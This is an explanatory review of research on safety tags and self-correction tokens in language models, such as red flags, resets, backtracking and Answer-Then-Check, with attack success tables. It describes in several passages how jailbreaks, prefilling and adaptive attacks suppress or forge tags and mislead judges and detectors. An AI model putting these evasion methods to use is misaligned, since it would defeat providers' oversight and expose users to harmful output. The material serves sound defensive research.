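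The flag requires no extra computation from the model while it is writing, because the model already calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step. The provider's program only has to read one more number, and it can save computation by stopping a harmful answer early. Most of the extra work is in training and tuning. The method has many settings, including three loss weights, the cutoff and the minimum distance, and Xhonneux and colleagues say they lacked the resources to tune them well. Better settings might improve on their results, but a developer would have to find them again for each new model.

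### Long conversations

Each training example contained a single request and answer, so it was unclear whether the flag would still work late in a conversation. Xhonneux and colleagues tested this with 50 chats and 50 harmful prompts. In one case, the user first asks about a picket line mentioned in a news article, then about a Californian climate law. After two harmless answers, the user asks how to build a bomb, and the attack supplies the beginning of a compliant reply.

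The flag's probability, measured at each token, stayed low during the model's harmless answers and rose sharply when harmful content appeared, both in the prefilled words and in the text the model then wrote. A filter that checks the flag at every token can therefore work without treating a conversation as suspicious just because it is long.

The low readings apply to the model's own turns, the only places where the flag was trained. The flag's probability on the user's messages has no clear meaning, so the filter should ignore it there. Otherwise, a user who pastes in a violent news report might trigger the flag before the model has answered.

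Long conversations also make a false flag more likely. Suppose that in harmless text the flag's probability exceeds the threshold at one position in 100,000, at random. An answer of 500 tokens then has a 0.5% chance of a false flag, and a conversation with 20 such answers has a 9.5% chance. A threshold that seems strict enough for single answers could therefore interrupt a noticeable share of long, harmless conversations. Requiring several high readings close together would reduce this, but the warning would come slightly later.

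The bomb request is also an abrupt change of subject, which should make the harm easy to notice. The test doesn't cover an attacker who moves from chemistry homework to explosives over 20 turns, with no single answer much worse than the one before. The model has access to the whole conversation when it flags harm, so it could in principle detect where the conversation is heading, but its training included no examples of harm that builds up over several turns.

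### From detection to mitigation

In a later version of the paper, Xhonneux and colleagues replaced "detection" in the title with "mitigation" and focused more on what a model can do with the flag. Because the flag is part of the vocabulary, the model can learn how to use it from examples in the prompt, without further training. They used such examples to get the model to stop and reason after a flag, then either abandon a harmful answer or correct a false alarm.

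The later version also reports that the flag carries over to languages that a model doesn't officially support, such as Japanese for Llama 3. This is encouraging for resistance to translated jailbreaks, and it supports the idea that the flag responds to the meaning of the text rather than to particular English words. But Japanese is widely written, and Llama 3 can read a good deal of it. The result may not hold for a language the model barely knows, or for a cipher that the attacker teaches it in the prompt.

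## Using the tag to restart or steer an answer

A filter that blocks a flagged answer leaves the user with a stock message. If the label instead changes what the model writes next, the user may still get something useful. This adds a new way to fail, since the model can label an answer correctly and then write a harmful replacement. The label's effect is also harder to measure, because these methods add a lot of safety training that would probably have made the models safer without any label.

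### Starting again after a reset token

To train the reset token in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, researchers at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University built examples from a request x, a safe answer y⁺ and an unsafe answer y⁻. The researchers cut y⁻ off at random points until a separate classifier, Llama Guard 2, judged the opening that remained, u, to be unsafe. The first training stage minimised

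L = − log p(reset, y⁺ | x, u) − log p(y⁺ | x).

The first term trains the model to reset and answer safely after reading an unsafe opening, and the second trains it on the safe answer in the ordinary way. Unlike Self-Guard's loss, neither term rewards the model for writing the unsafe text.

After this stage alone, Llama 3 8B reset in only 0.2% of its answers to harmful requests, and Gemma 2 2B in 2.4%. The second stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In some pairs, the better answer was u followed by a reset and y⁺, and the worse one was the whole of y⁻. In others, the better answer was y⁺, and the worse one began like y⁺, reset for no reason and continued with y⁻. After DPO, the reset rates rose to 49.9% for Llama and 60.6% for Gemma.

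Xhonneux and colleagues had avoided this kind of training because it might make harmful text more likely before the reset. The loss doesn't do so directly. DPO compares the log-probabilities of the two answers, and in the first kind of pair both begin with u, so its contribution cancels:

log p(u, reset, y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x) = log p(reset, y⁺ | x, u) − log p(rest of y⁻ | x, u).

Training could still make u more likely indirectly, since the model uses the same weights at every position.

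The researchers also trained baseline models on the same data without the reset token. They gave both versions 1,033 harmful requests and had Llama Guard 2 judge the answers. The share of unsafe answers was 5.2% for the Llama baseline and 1.5% for the version with resets, compared with 10.8% and 6.1% for Gemma. On MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness scored out of 10, the version with resets scored slightly higher than the baseline for Llama (7.12 against 6.68) and slightly lower for Gemma (4.96 against 5.20).

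The baseline was trained on the same safety data, so these differences come from the reset training. But some of the benefit may not require the model to reset. When the researchers lowered the reset token's logit by 20, which divides its odds by almost 500 million, the Llama model's rate of unsafe answers about doubled, to roughly 3%. That is still below the baseline's 5.2%, so if the change stopped nearly all resets, more than half of the improvement came from other effects of the training.

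The model also produces the token after safe text. The Llama baseline answered about 5% of the requests unsafely, yet the trained model reset on half of the requests. Unless training had made unsafe openings far more common, most resets discarded a safe opening. In one published example, the model declined to write a guide to spreading fake news, reset, and declined again more formally. Since the models almost never reset on ordinary requests, the token seems to be partly a label on the request.

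In these tests the models always chose the most probable next token. The gap was wider when they sampled at random, with 14.4% unsafe answers for the Llama baseline and 2.8% with resets. When the researchers drew 10 answers to each request, at least one was unsafe for 66% of requests on the baseline and 16% with resets. If every answer with resets had the same independent 2.8% chance of being unsafe, about 25% of requests would get at least one unsafe answer, so the failures must cluster on particular requests.

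### Resets under attack

The researchers then tried four attacks. They assumed that the attacker had the model's weights and knew about the reset token, but had to get the harmful answer through a provider's program that kept the token out of prompts.

| Attack | Llama baseline | Llama with resets | Llama reset rate | Gemma baseline | Gemma with resets | Gemma reset rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
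| Prefilling | 85.0% | 2.6% | 98.9% | 50.4% | 11.6% | 92.7% |
| Optimised suffix | 62.5% | 16.5% | 69.0% | 77.0% | 32.0% | 53.0% |
| Suffix that also suppresses resets | 73.0% | 21.0% | 36.5% | 82.0% | 27.5% | 34.5% |
| AutoDAN | 84.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% | 82.0% | 60.0% | 23.5% |

Resets worked best against prefilling, which resembles the training. In both, the model reads an unsafe opening that it may not have generated and has to abandon it.

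The third attack is adaptive. It searches for a suffix that makes a harmful answer likely, with a penalty wherever the reset token's probability exceeds about 0.7%. As the model writes further before resetting, the search suppresses the token over more of the text. The attack took about four times the usual computation, but it did only slightly better than the ordinary suffix attack on Llama and slightly worse on Gemma. Suppressing a token at every position is apparently hard for this kind of search.

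AutoDAN, which evolves long role-play prompts and doesn't account for the reset token, succeeded against Llama 37% of the time, compared with the 21% above. The researchers didn't try combining its prompts with a penalty on resets, which would probably have been a stronger test.

Restarting can fail even after a correct label, as it did with AutoDAN. Llama reset in 84.5% of these attempts and failed to reset in 15.5%. Since 37% of attempts succeeded, at least 21.5% of all attempts must have produced a harmful answer after a reset. The jailbreak is still in the prompt when the model starts again, so it can work a second time. If the provider had sent a stock refusal after every reset, an option the researchers mention, the success rate would have been at most 15.5%. Users would have lost little, because the models hardly ever reset on ordinary requests.

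On the harmful test requests, resetting made users of the Llama model wait about a second longer for the first useful token and reduced the number of useful tokens per second by about 12%. Lowering the reset token's logit by 5 removed most of this slowdown and kept safety at a similar level. Resetting had a negligible effect on speed for ordinary requests.

### Replacing only the faulty passage

*BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025), short for "backtracking for safety", trained models to edit their answers instead of starting again. When the model detects a faulty passage, it writes a backtrack token, copies the passage, writes a replace token and gives a corrected version. It then continues the answer. The provider's program uses the copy to identify which words to remove.

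Each safety policy can have its own pair of tokens. A provider could make the token for medical advice less likely for a medical researcher without changing the token for racism.

Sel and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B write 128,000 questions and answers, inserting harmful sentences and corrections into the answers. Some of the faults are so minor that few providers would want to discard a whole answer over them. One answer describes a good leader with "He is smart and confident", and the correction changes "He" to "They".

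BSAFE was tested only against prefilling. In 100 test cases, the supplied start of the answer began helpfully and then turned harmful, and Gemini 2.0 judged how the model continued. The attack succeeded in 52% of cases against the ordinary Gemma 2 9B and in 9% with BSAFE. On 300 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI test set, BSAFE reduced the success rate from 61.0% to 5.7%.

A version of the model trained to reset still failed on 45% of the 100 cases. Sel and colleagues take this as evidence that going back partway works better than starting over. However, the reset method teaches a model to turn from harmful answers to refusals, whereas the test consists largely of acceptable answers that go wrong in the middle, like BSAFE's training examples. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the tokens with the effect of training data that better matches the test. Separating the two would have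 required a model trained on the same corrections without the tokens.

BSAFE left scores on two sets of mathematics problems almost unchanged, but its training data included problems from both sets. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, a later paper by several of the same researchers, reports that a model trained on data generated with the BSAFE method won only 28.2% of comparisons with an ordinary instruction-tuned model on chat questions. It attributes this result to generic questions and low-quality answers in the generated data, so the tokens may not be the cause.

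The tokens can also protect a model whose provider lets customers fine-tune it. Sel and colleagues let the model learn normally from the customer's data at most positions. Where the original model gave the backtracking tokens a combined probability above 1%, they trained it to keep those probabilities instead. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, prefilling worked on 7.7% of the HEx-PHI requests, compared with 80.3% under an earlier method that protects mainly the first few tokens of an answer. Sel and colleagues' method requires the provider to control the fine-tuning, so it doesn't protect models with open weights.

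### Going back a set number of tokens

Copying out the faulty passage is slow and produces more harmful text. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* replaces the copy with a category token and a token giving the number of tokens to delete.

Suppose a model writes 300 good tokens and then a 12-token insult. It marks the insult as toxic with a special token, writes another that means "go back 12", and continues. The program removes the insult and both special tokens, so the user sees the 300 good tokens followed by the new text. To keep the user from seeing the insult before it is removed, the program has to hold back the latest part of the answer. If a faulty passage is longer than this buffer, the user will already have seen some of it. This format saved about 73 tokens per correction compared with BSAFE's.

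In the first training stage, the researchers take good answers written by the model itself and insert a harmful passage at a plausible point. They therefore know exactly how far the model should go back and how the answer should continue. Models trained on this data nearly matched the ordinary model on chat questions, winning 49.4% of comparisons.

In the second stage, the model writes its own answers and another language model, the critic, judges them. Training then favours behaviour that earns a higher reward.

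| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer without going back | +1 |
| Writes something harmful and leaves it | −1 |
| Deletes a harmful passage and continues well | +1 |
| Deletes a harmful passage and continues badly | −0.2 |
| Deletes a harmless passage | −0.5 |

These rewards imply a threshold for going back. Let h be the chance that a passage is harmful, and suppose the model always continues well after a deletion. Going back earns h − 0.5(1 − h) on average and leaving the passage earns (1 − h) − h, so going back is better when h is above 3/7, or about 43%. If the model always continued badly, h would have to exceed about 65%. A model that follows these rewards should make fewer needless corrections than the reset models did. However, it earns as much for writing harmful text and deleting it as for never writing it, so the rewards do little to discourage harmful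 text if the model can reliably correct itself.

The tests used harmful requests from LMSYS, a collection of real chats, both alone and with harmful text inserted partway through the answer. These are the attack success rates for Llama 3 8B:

| Training | Harmful request | Harmful text inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 27% | 81% |
| Reinforcement learning without backtracking | 25% | 61% |
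| Circuit breakers | 20% | 18% |
| Backtracking, first stage only | 16% | 5% |
| Backtracking, both stages | 1% | 3% |

The first stage of backtracking training was enough to handle inserted text, which looks much like the examples used in that stage. The second stage produced most of the improvement on plain harmful requests, probably because it trained the model on its own mistakes.

To measure how much the tokens themselves contribute, the researchers took a fully trained model, apparently Llama 3 1B, and prevented it from writing any token that signals backtracking. The attack success rate rose from 1% to 18%, compared with 24% for ordinary instruction tuning. Blocking the tokens therefore removed 17 of the 23 percentage points by which the model had improved on ordinary instruction tuning. When the researchers blocked the tokens only in the middle of an answer, the rate was 7%.

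The trained model may have come to rely on corrections, so blocking them could make it look worse than a model that never had them. But reinforcement learning without backtracking achieved only 22% on the same model, which agrees with the result of blocking corrections. Together, these comparisons are much clearer evidence for the label than BSAFE provides.

The method still worked with a less accurate critic. The main critic agreed with about 98% of the labels on 100 hand-made examples, but training with one that agreed with only 82% still brought the success rate on harmful requests down to between 2% and 4%. The researchers also repeated the adaptive suffix attack from the reset study. It succeeded as often as the ordinary suffix attack, 4.7% of the time on one set of requests and 4.3% on another. This is encouraging, but the adaptive attack may have gained nothing from knowing the defence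 simply because its search was poor.

Each model took about 800 hours of processor time to train. On benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, the models scored within half a percentage point of the ordinary models. Those benchmarks would reveal whether a model deletes parts of its calculations, but not whether it removes harmless sentences from a medical explanation or a crime novel.

### Drafting an answer and checking it first

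A model can also do its correcting before it begins the answer that the user will read. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, call their version Answer-Then-Check. The model writes three parts:

1. A summary, one to five sentences long, of the answer it would give.
2. An analysis of whether that summary breaks a safety policy.
3. A full answer if the summary is acceptable, and otherwise a refusal or a safer reply.

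The provider's program removes the first two parts. It doesn't need to read the verdict, because the model itself acts on it. The summary, like a full answer before an end tag, can reveal harm that a disguised request hides, but it takes much less compute to write.

The training set has 80,426 examples: 12,412 plainly harmful requests, 16,179 plainly harmless requests, 22,763 harmful requests inside jailbreaks, and 29,072 harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks. An uncensored model answered the harmful requests, and the researchers kept only the answers that Llama Guard 3 judged unsafe. Other models then summarised the answers and wrote the safety analyses.

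Cao and colleagues tested the method on 313 harmful requests. Llama Guard 3 judged the answers, with these attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Attack | Original model | With Llama Guard 3 as filter | Similar data, no check | With check | With check and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 73.8% | 49.2% | 67.1% | 30.4% | 3.2% |
| TAP | 57.5% | 34.2% | 39.6% | 15.0% | 0.3% |
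| PAP | 35.1% | 28.4% | 24.0% | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| ReNeLLM | 33.9% | 7.0% | 32.3% | 11.8% | 0.3% |
| GPTFuzzer | 86.3% | 0.3% | 5.8% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| DeepInception | 47.6% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

PAIR, TAP, ReNeLLM and GPTFuzzer revise their prompts based on the target model's responses, but none of them includes a step aimed at the check itself.

The column for similar data helps to separate the effect of the check from that of the safety data. It gives results for a model trained to answer or refuse directly, using 262,000 examples in WildJailbreak, the collection from which Cao and colleagues took most of their requests. The model with the check did much better against five of the six attacks in the table, and slightly better against GPTFuzzer.

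Part of the advantage comes from the new training set, which also included prompts made with PAIR, PAP and GPTFuzzer, but the check itself also seems to help. It still cut the success rate by more than half against TAP and ReNeLLM, which were new to both models. Cao and colleagues also trained a model with the check on WildJailbreak requests alone, using about 63,000 examples, and it beat the direct version against several attacks.

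In a smaller group of tests, training on 500 examples worked nearly as well as training on the full set. Like Self-Guard's small training set, this result suggests that the model could already recognise much of the harm.

Llama Guard 3 was both the filter and the judge, but harmful answers still got through because the filter received each answer with the jailbreak prompt, while the judge received it with the plain request. With PAIR, 49.2% of attempts ended in an answer that Llama Guard 3 passed as the filter but classified as harmful as the judge. The attacker's prompt can therefore mislead a separate classifier that reads it, as well as a model that labels its own answer.

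Reinforcement learning brought the success rates close to zero. The training used Llama Guard as a source of reward, so the model could have learned to satisfy that classifier in particular. But two other judges gave similar results, and one rated only 0.4% of the answers harmful.

The safer models also refused fewer harmless requests. The average refusal rate over three test sets fell from 6.7% for the original Llama model to 5.0% with the check and 3.2% with reinforcement learning. The many harmless examples that look like jailbreaks probably explain much of this. However, the models' average score on mathematics, programming and general knowledge fell from 61.9% to 59.8% with the check and 57.6% with reinforcement learning.

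When a request concerns self-harm, a block message may be the wrong response, but a filter that only blocks can't offer anything else. Cao and colleagues included 524 examples of supportive replies to such requests. In 153 tests, many of which used jailbreaks to disguise the request, a judging model preferred the trained Llama model's reply to a plain refusal about 95% of the time.

Writing the summary and analysis made Qwen 2.5 7B about a third slower on mathematics problems, taking 77 seconds instead of 58 for the whole set. The model was faster on harmful requests under attack, taking 46 seconds instead of 177, because a refusal is much shorter than a harmful answer. Adding 1,000 ordinary examples without the check taught the model to skip it on normal questions, which reduced the mathematics time to 62 seconds. On Llama, adding these examples raised the average attack success rate in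 four tests from 3.7% to 5.0%.

### Whether the draft could expose harmful content

Unlike a one-word label, the check may itself contain unsafe content, because the model is trained to begin by summarising the harmful answer to a harmful request. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that providers hide the summary, as many already hide their models' reasoning.

How much this matters depends on the subject. Five sentences about a fraudulent email probably add little to what the attacker already knows, but five on how to make a pathogen more dangerous could contain the one idea the attacker lacked. The low success rates hold only if the program removes the draft every time, even when an attacker persuades the model to write it in the wrong place or repeat it in the final answer. Anyone with the model's weights can read the draft.

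Reinforcement learning reduces the risk, because it rewards safe summaries as well as safe answers. According to Cao and colleagues, the resulting model writes safe summaries under several attacks, so a provider could even show them to users. But if the summary written for a harmful request is already harmless, the model must have detected the problem before drafting anything, and the analysis has no harmful answer to examine. Some of the near-zero attack success rates may come from better judgement of the request rather than from checking the answer.

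In one attack, the attacker prefilled the opening of the check with what appears to be an empty summary, so the model had to judge the request without a draft. The success rate rose from 10.2% to 21.7% on PAIR prompts prepared against a different model, but stayed below 5% for two other jailbreaks and for plain requests. The draft seems to matter most when the request is well disguised, as the method's rationale predicts. Even without a draft, the model trained with this method did better on the PAIR prompts than the directly trained model, which failed on 55.3% of them.

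### Steering with a tag learned in pretraining

The models described so far learned their tags after pretraining. Maini and colleagues put tags into the pretraining text of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They tried tags covering 3%, 5% and 10% of the length of each unsafe passage, and 5% gave the lowest attack success rate.

In the harmful training text, the tag is the next token about one time in 20, so a model that has learned the pattern perfectly should give it a probability of about 5% even when the harm is obvious. The steering program, Safe Beam Search, only needs to compare these probabilities between continuations.

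Suppose a user asks for a message that tricks a pensioner into revealing her bank PIN. The program keeps two possible beginnings, "Dear" with a probability of 50% and "I" with 20%. It extends each with its two most likely next words, then checks how likely the tag is after each extension.

| Continuation | Probability | Probability of the tag next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dear customer" | 50% × 80% = 40% | 4.5% | Dropped |
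| "Dear Mrs" | 50% × 10% = 5% | 3.0% | Dropped |
| "I can't" | 20% × 60% = 12% | 0.2% | Kept |
| "I am" | 20% × 30% = 6% | 1.0% | Kept |

The program drops the half of the continuations with the highest tag probabilities. Only two remain, so it keeps both. An ordinary beam search would have kept "Dear customer" and "I can't", with the fraudulent message still ranked first.

The program always drops half of the continuations, without checking whether any of them is harmful in absolute terms. In a bread recipe, the tag probabilities might run from 0.01% to 0.02%, and the program would still discard the upper half, perhaps including the best wording. If a jailbreak has made every likely continuation harmful, the program keeps the less suspicious half and continues from there. It also checks only one token ahead, so it can't avoid continuations that become harmful later.

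The search also needs more computation. With 5 beginnings and 10 possible next tokens for each, the program must run the model on 50 continuations at every step to find their tag probabilities, whereas an ordinary search would run it on 5.

### The tag's share of the improvement

Besides adding the tag, Maini and colleagues made other changes to the pretraining text. They had a model rewrite moderately harmful web pages with explanations of the risks. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and used those dialogues to write educational texts about ethics. They measured the attack success rate as they added each kind of data, after fine-tuning the models on school mathematics. Such fine-tuning tends to weaken refusals even though the problems are harmless.

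| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Safest text only | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same with the tag | 8.4% |

The other data account for 18.8 points of the total reduction, and adding the tag accounts for 11.6. The second figure may also include the effect of Safe Beam Search, which can't work without the tag. This step had a slightly larger relative effect, removing 58% of the attacks that still succeeded, while the other data had removed 48%. Maini and colleagues added the tag last, so its effect on a model without the other data could be larger or smaller.

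They also compared tagging during pretraining with tagging only during fine-tuning. Attacks succeeded about 8% of the time against the first model and 30% against the second, from which they conclude that a tag learned late is easily lost. The comparison probably overstates the effect of timing, because the second model had standard pretraining, whereas the first seems to have also had the rewritten text, refusals and moral education. Those alone brought the rate down to 20.0%. A fairer test would give both models the same pretraining data and vary only when they first see the tag.

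After instruction tuning with safety examples, attack success rates were near zero for all the models, and the differences between them reappeared only after the mathematics fine-tuning. A developer who tested a model straight after safety training could easily conclude that changes to pretraining had achieved nothing.

### When to introduce the tag

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, by many of the same researchers, varied when models began training on the full set of safety data. Its models also had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. One model received the full set from the beginning, while two others trained only on safe text until 20% or 60% of the way through. A fourth trained only on safe text throughout.

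The best point in pretraining to start depended on how the provider generates answers. With Safe Beam Search, starting at the beginning gave the lowest attack success rates. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% of pretraining gave the safest models, both straight after pretraining and after instruction tuning. These two starting points also worked best against optimised suffixes. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at the beginning or after 20% was best for ordinary sampling. The model that saw only safe text was the least safe straight after pretraining, which agrees with the earlier finding that removing harmful text can backfire.

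It makes sense that the search works better when training on safety data begins earlier, because the search depends on accurate tag predictions and the model has more tagged text to learn from. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states. These separated safe from harmful text more cleanly when the safety data began earlier, especially when the data included the tag.

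However, a model that starts after 60% of training has only 240 billion tokens left in which to see tagged text, compared with 600 billion for one that starts at the beginning. The advantage for Safe Beam Search could come from the amount of tagged text rather than its timing. The rewritten text and refusals also started at the same time as the tag, so the results can't show when a developer should introduce the tag by itself.

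Introducing safety data early did not seem to make the models less capable. Average scores on seven benchmarks were 37.2% when the safety data began at the start, 36.7% after a 20% delay and 35.6% after a 60% delay. Models with earlier safety data also complied with more harmless requests under ordinary sampling. Safe Beam Search can also lose a good answer, because generation ends if the model still writes the tag. The researchers suggest that providers then send a stock refusal, which is the kind of block message that steering was supposed to avoid.

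## How tags are manipulated, suppressed or removed

An attacker gets past a tag filter by obtaining a harmful answer that the filter releases or that no filter checks. This can happen in five ways, which differ in the access the attacker needs and in what the provider can do about them.

| Failure | What happens | Least access needed | Main countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tag | The answer carries no label | Black-box | Request the label again, then block |
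| Forged tag | The label in the text is not the model's own verdict | Black-box | Secret or reserved tokens |
| Wrong tag | The model labels a harmful answer "harmless" | Black-box | Training the judge, or adding a second one |
| Lost tag | Fine-tuning removes the habit of labelling | Fine-tuning interface | Restore the tag from stored weights |
| Ignored tag | The attacker reads the answer despite the label | White-box | None |

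The filter can't distinguish a forged tag from a wrong one, although they need different remedies. Hiding the tag's wording can prevent forgery, but it doesn't help when the model mistakes a harmful answer for a harmless one.

### Answers without a tag

A prompt can stop the model from writing the tag, though the model can also omit it by accident. Wang and colleagues partly anticipated this in Self-Guard. They trained the model to add the tag instead of relying on the standing instruction alone, because some jailbreaks are designed to override instructions. But when their filter can't find a tag, it only issues a warning, and their attack success rates don't show how often a prompt could suppress the tag.

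Blocking untagged answers is safer than releasing them, and it needn't block many harmless ones. Suppose a model omits the tag on 1% of harmless answers, while a prompt aimed at the tag suppresses it on half of the harmful ones. Releasing untagged answers would let through that half of the harmful answers, whereas blocking them would stop 1% of the harmless ones, most of which the provider can recover by requesting the label again. STShield requests the label separately for every answer, but a provider could do so only for untagged answers. It could also reserve a few tokens for the label, so that a length limit never cuts it off.

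The rule only works if harmless answers carry a label too. The red flag token is meant to mark only harmful text, so if it is missing, the answer may be harmless or an attack may have suppressed the flag, and the filter can't distinguish the two cases. Reset tokens have the same weakness. Reading the flag's probability doesn't solve this, because the filter will still release the answer if an attack keeps that probability low.

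### Forged tags and secret codes

Anyone can type Self-Guard's tags, and its filter can't distinguish the model's verdict from the same characters written for another reason. For instance, the model could write "[harmless]" because a user innocently asked it to translate a sentence that ends with that tag. An attacker who knows the tag could try to make the model write it.

To protect the tag, Wang and colleagues suggested replacing the two words with codes that only the developer knows. They trained a model, apparently Vicuna 1.1, with several pairs of labels and repeated their test with the nine published jailbreaks.

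| Label for harmful answers | Label for harmless answers | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| "harmful" in square brackets | "harmless" in square brackets | 5.20% |
| "harmful" in angle brackets | "harmless" in angle brackets | 5.45% |
| cat | dog | 4.70% |
| 1234 | 5678 | 5.20% |
| cat1234 | dog5678 | 5.75% |
| "harmful" in square brackets | 5678 | 4.95% |

The rates range from 4.70% to 5.75%, or 94 to 115 answers out of 2,000, and differences this small could be due to chance. A model can therefore learn an arbitrary code as a label, even a word with an unrelated meaning. Wang and colleagues conclude that codes are a feasible way to protect the tag. But none of the nine jailbreaks targets the tag, so the test doesn't show whether codes protect it from attack.

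The codes are meant to stop gradient-based attacks, in which a program adjusts the prompt until a chosen output becomes likely. An attacker can't raise the probability of a word they don't know. But anyone with the deployed model's weights would see the codes as soon as they ran it, so secrecy only helps against attackers who prepare their prompts on a different model. The developer also has to keep the codes from leaking. Wang and colleagues advise filtering them out of every answer, but Self-Guard's standing instruction includes the tags, and models sometimes disclose their instructions. Leaving the codes out of the instruction would be safer, if the model still used them reliably.

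A reserved token is probably a better solution. Xhonneux and colleagues used one of the spare special tokens already in the models' vocabularies for the red flag. A provider can delete such a token from everything the user sends, so keeping it secret matters much less. But an attacker doesn't need to write or even know the tag to make a harmful answer look harmless to the model.

### Why the attacker has to know the defence

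Older research on classifiers shows how badly a defence can do against an attack designed for it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen published defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer. They got around all thirteen, and most of the defended classifiers were no more accurate under attack than an undefended one.

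Hardly any defence papers included adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020, including almost all of the thirteen original papers. Many of these had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence. Others had given the search a poor objective, so even a perfect search might not have found a successful attack. Tramèr and colleagues used only known techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. But they had to fit each attack to the defence, and no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen.

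To meet this standard, a test of a tag has to search for prompts that produce both a harmful answer and a harmless label, because the attacker needs both. An attack designed only to prevent refusals is not adaptive in this sense, even if it revises its prompts many times.

The comparison with classifiers has limits. All thirteen defences were claimed to withstand an attacker with the model's weights, while tags are usually claimed to work only when the provider controls the output. Searching for effective text is also harder than making small numerical changes to an input, so an attack on a language model can easily fail because the search was poor. A failed attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a tag than for a classifier.

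### Attacking the answer and the verdict together

*Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* comes closer to this standard. The researchers had a model judge the request, the answer or both in a separate call. They added an optimised suffix to 100 harmful requests. When they aimed the suffix only at Vicuna 7B, the model answering the requests, the attack succeeded 95% of the time without a judge and between 0% and 3% of the time with Vicuna as the judge too.

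They then attacked the model and the judge together. In most of these tests, they added a string to the request, with either separate parts for the model and the judge or one part aimed at both. They also had the model repeat in its answer a string designed to attack the judge, which was the only way to reach a judge that never saw the request. The last column of the table shows the share of the model's answers that got past the judge, calculated from their results.

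| What the judge read | Attack | Answered by the model | Reached the user | Missed by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Separate parts | 61% | 59% | 97% |
| Request | Shared string, goals in turn | 40% | 18% | 45% |
| Request | Shared string, goals together | 81% | 57% | 70% |
| Request and answer | Separate parts | 57% | 49% | 86% |
| Request and answer | Shared string, goals in turn | 30% | 2% | 7% |
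| Request and answer | Shared string, goals together | 43% | 21% | 49% |
| Request and answer | String repeated in the answer | 80% | 21% | 26% |
| Answer | String repeated in the answer | 67% | 67% | 100% |

Attacks on the model were less effective when they also had to mislead the judge. The model answered between 30% and 81% of the requests, compared with 95% before. The tag's supporters would expect this, because an attacker has to meet two conditions at once. But the judge also became much less reliable. It had caught nearly everything when attacks weren't designed to mislead it. When they were, it missed about half or more in five of the eight tests.

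The attack succeeded most often when the judge could not see the user's prompt, although that arrangement might seem the safest. An attacker who can influence the model's answer can reach the judge through it. When the judge also read the prompt, it caught about three quarters of these attacks, perhaps because the prompt made their purpose plain. The attack depends on the model following an odd instruction to repeat a string, which Llama 2 did only 29% of the time. With Llama 2 as both model and judge, the attack succeeded in 21% of cases, compared with 45% for an ordinary suffix and no judge.

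The choice of judge also mattered. When GPT-4 read the request and answer, 1% to 10% of the attacks with added strings got through, although the researchers had apparently prepared those strings against Vicuna. OpenAI's moderation service let through all of Vicuna's answers in the same tests.

The researchers counted any answer without a refusal phrase as harmful, which probably overstates the success rates. But they describe their attacks as baselines and say stronger ones are possible.

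The near-zero rates for the original attack may also make Vicuna look like a better judge than it was. When the researchers added the unoptimised starting string for their search to 100 safe requests, Vicuna flagged 91 as harmful. Llama 2 flagged 11, and Llama 3 and GPT-4 flagged none. Vicuna was evidently reacting to strange-looking text as well as to harm, and a jailbreak written in ordinary prose wouldn't trigger that reaction.

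An end tag is most like a judge that reads both the request and the answer, except that the model writes the tag in the same turn as the answer, without a new prompt. Training could make the tag more accurate than an untrained judge of this kind, but the model's leniency towards text it has just written could make it less accurate.

### Attacking a detector that reads the prompt

*SELFDEFEND* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) ran two copies of a model side by side, one to answer the user's prompt and the other to check the prompt for harm. The program holds back the answer until the second copy replies "No", meaning that it found no harm. This label can't draw on anything in the answer, but the check adds almost no delay. With GPT-4 in both roles, the average success rate of ten kinds of attack fell from about 32% to 5%.

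The researchers also trained dedicated detectors by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on GPT-4's verdicts on 38,961 prompts. One detector quotes the harmful part of the prompt. The other summarises what the user wants, then judges the summary.

Wang and colleagues' adaptive tests included PAIR, TAP and LLM-Fuzzer, which all revise their prompts in response to a system's replies. The researchers had already run these attacks against GPT-3.5 alone and checked the resulting prompts with the detector. In the adaptive tests, they ran the attacks against the whole protected system. The table gives the attack success rates.

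| Attack | Quoting detector, prompts made without it | Quoting detector, prompts made against it | Summarising detector, prompts made without it | Summarising detector, prompts made against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 7% | 22% | 12% | 25% |
| TAP | 17% | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 3% | 17% | 3% | 14% |

PAIR and LLM-Fuzzer succeeded two to six times as often when they could respond to the defence as when their prompts were prepared against the undefended model, even though neither has a step designed for the detector. TAP's results hardly changed. A provider who tested only with the prepared prompts would have greatly underestimated PAIR and LLM-Fuzzer.

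In a harder test, the researchers aimed one part of the prompt at Llama 2 and another at the detector. With optimised strings, Llama 2 answered 43% of the requests and 32% also got past the quoting detector. For the summarising detector, the figures were 47% and 4%. Two other attacks got past both Llama 2 and the detector at most 15% of the time, whichever detector was used.

The researchers also attacked detectors in isolation, counting an attack as successful when the detector classified a harmful input as harmless. One of these detectors was Phute and colleagues' second query to an untrained model.

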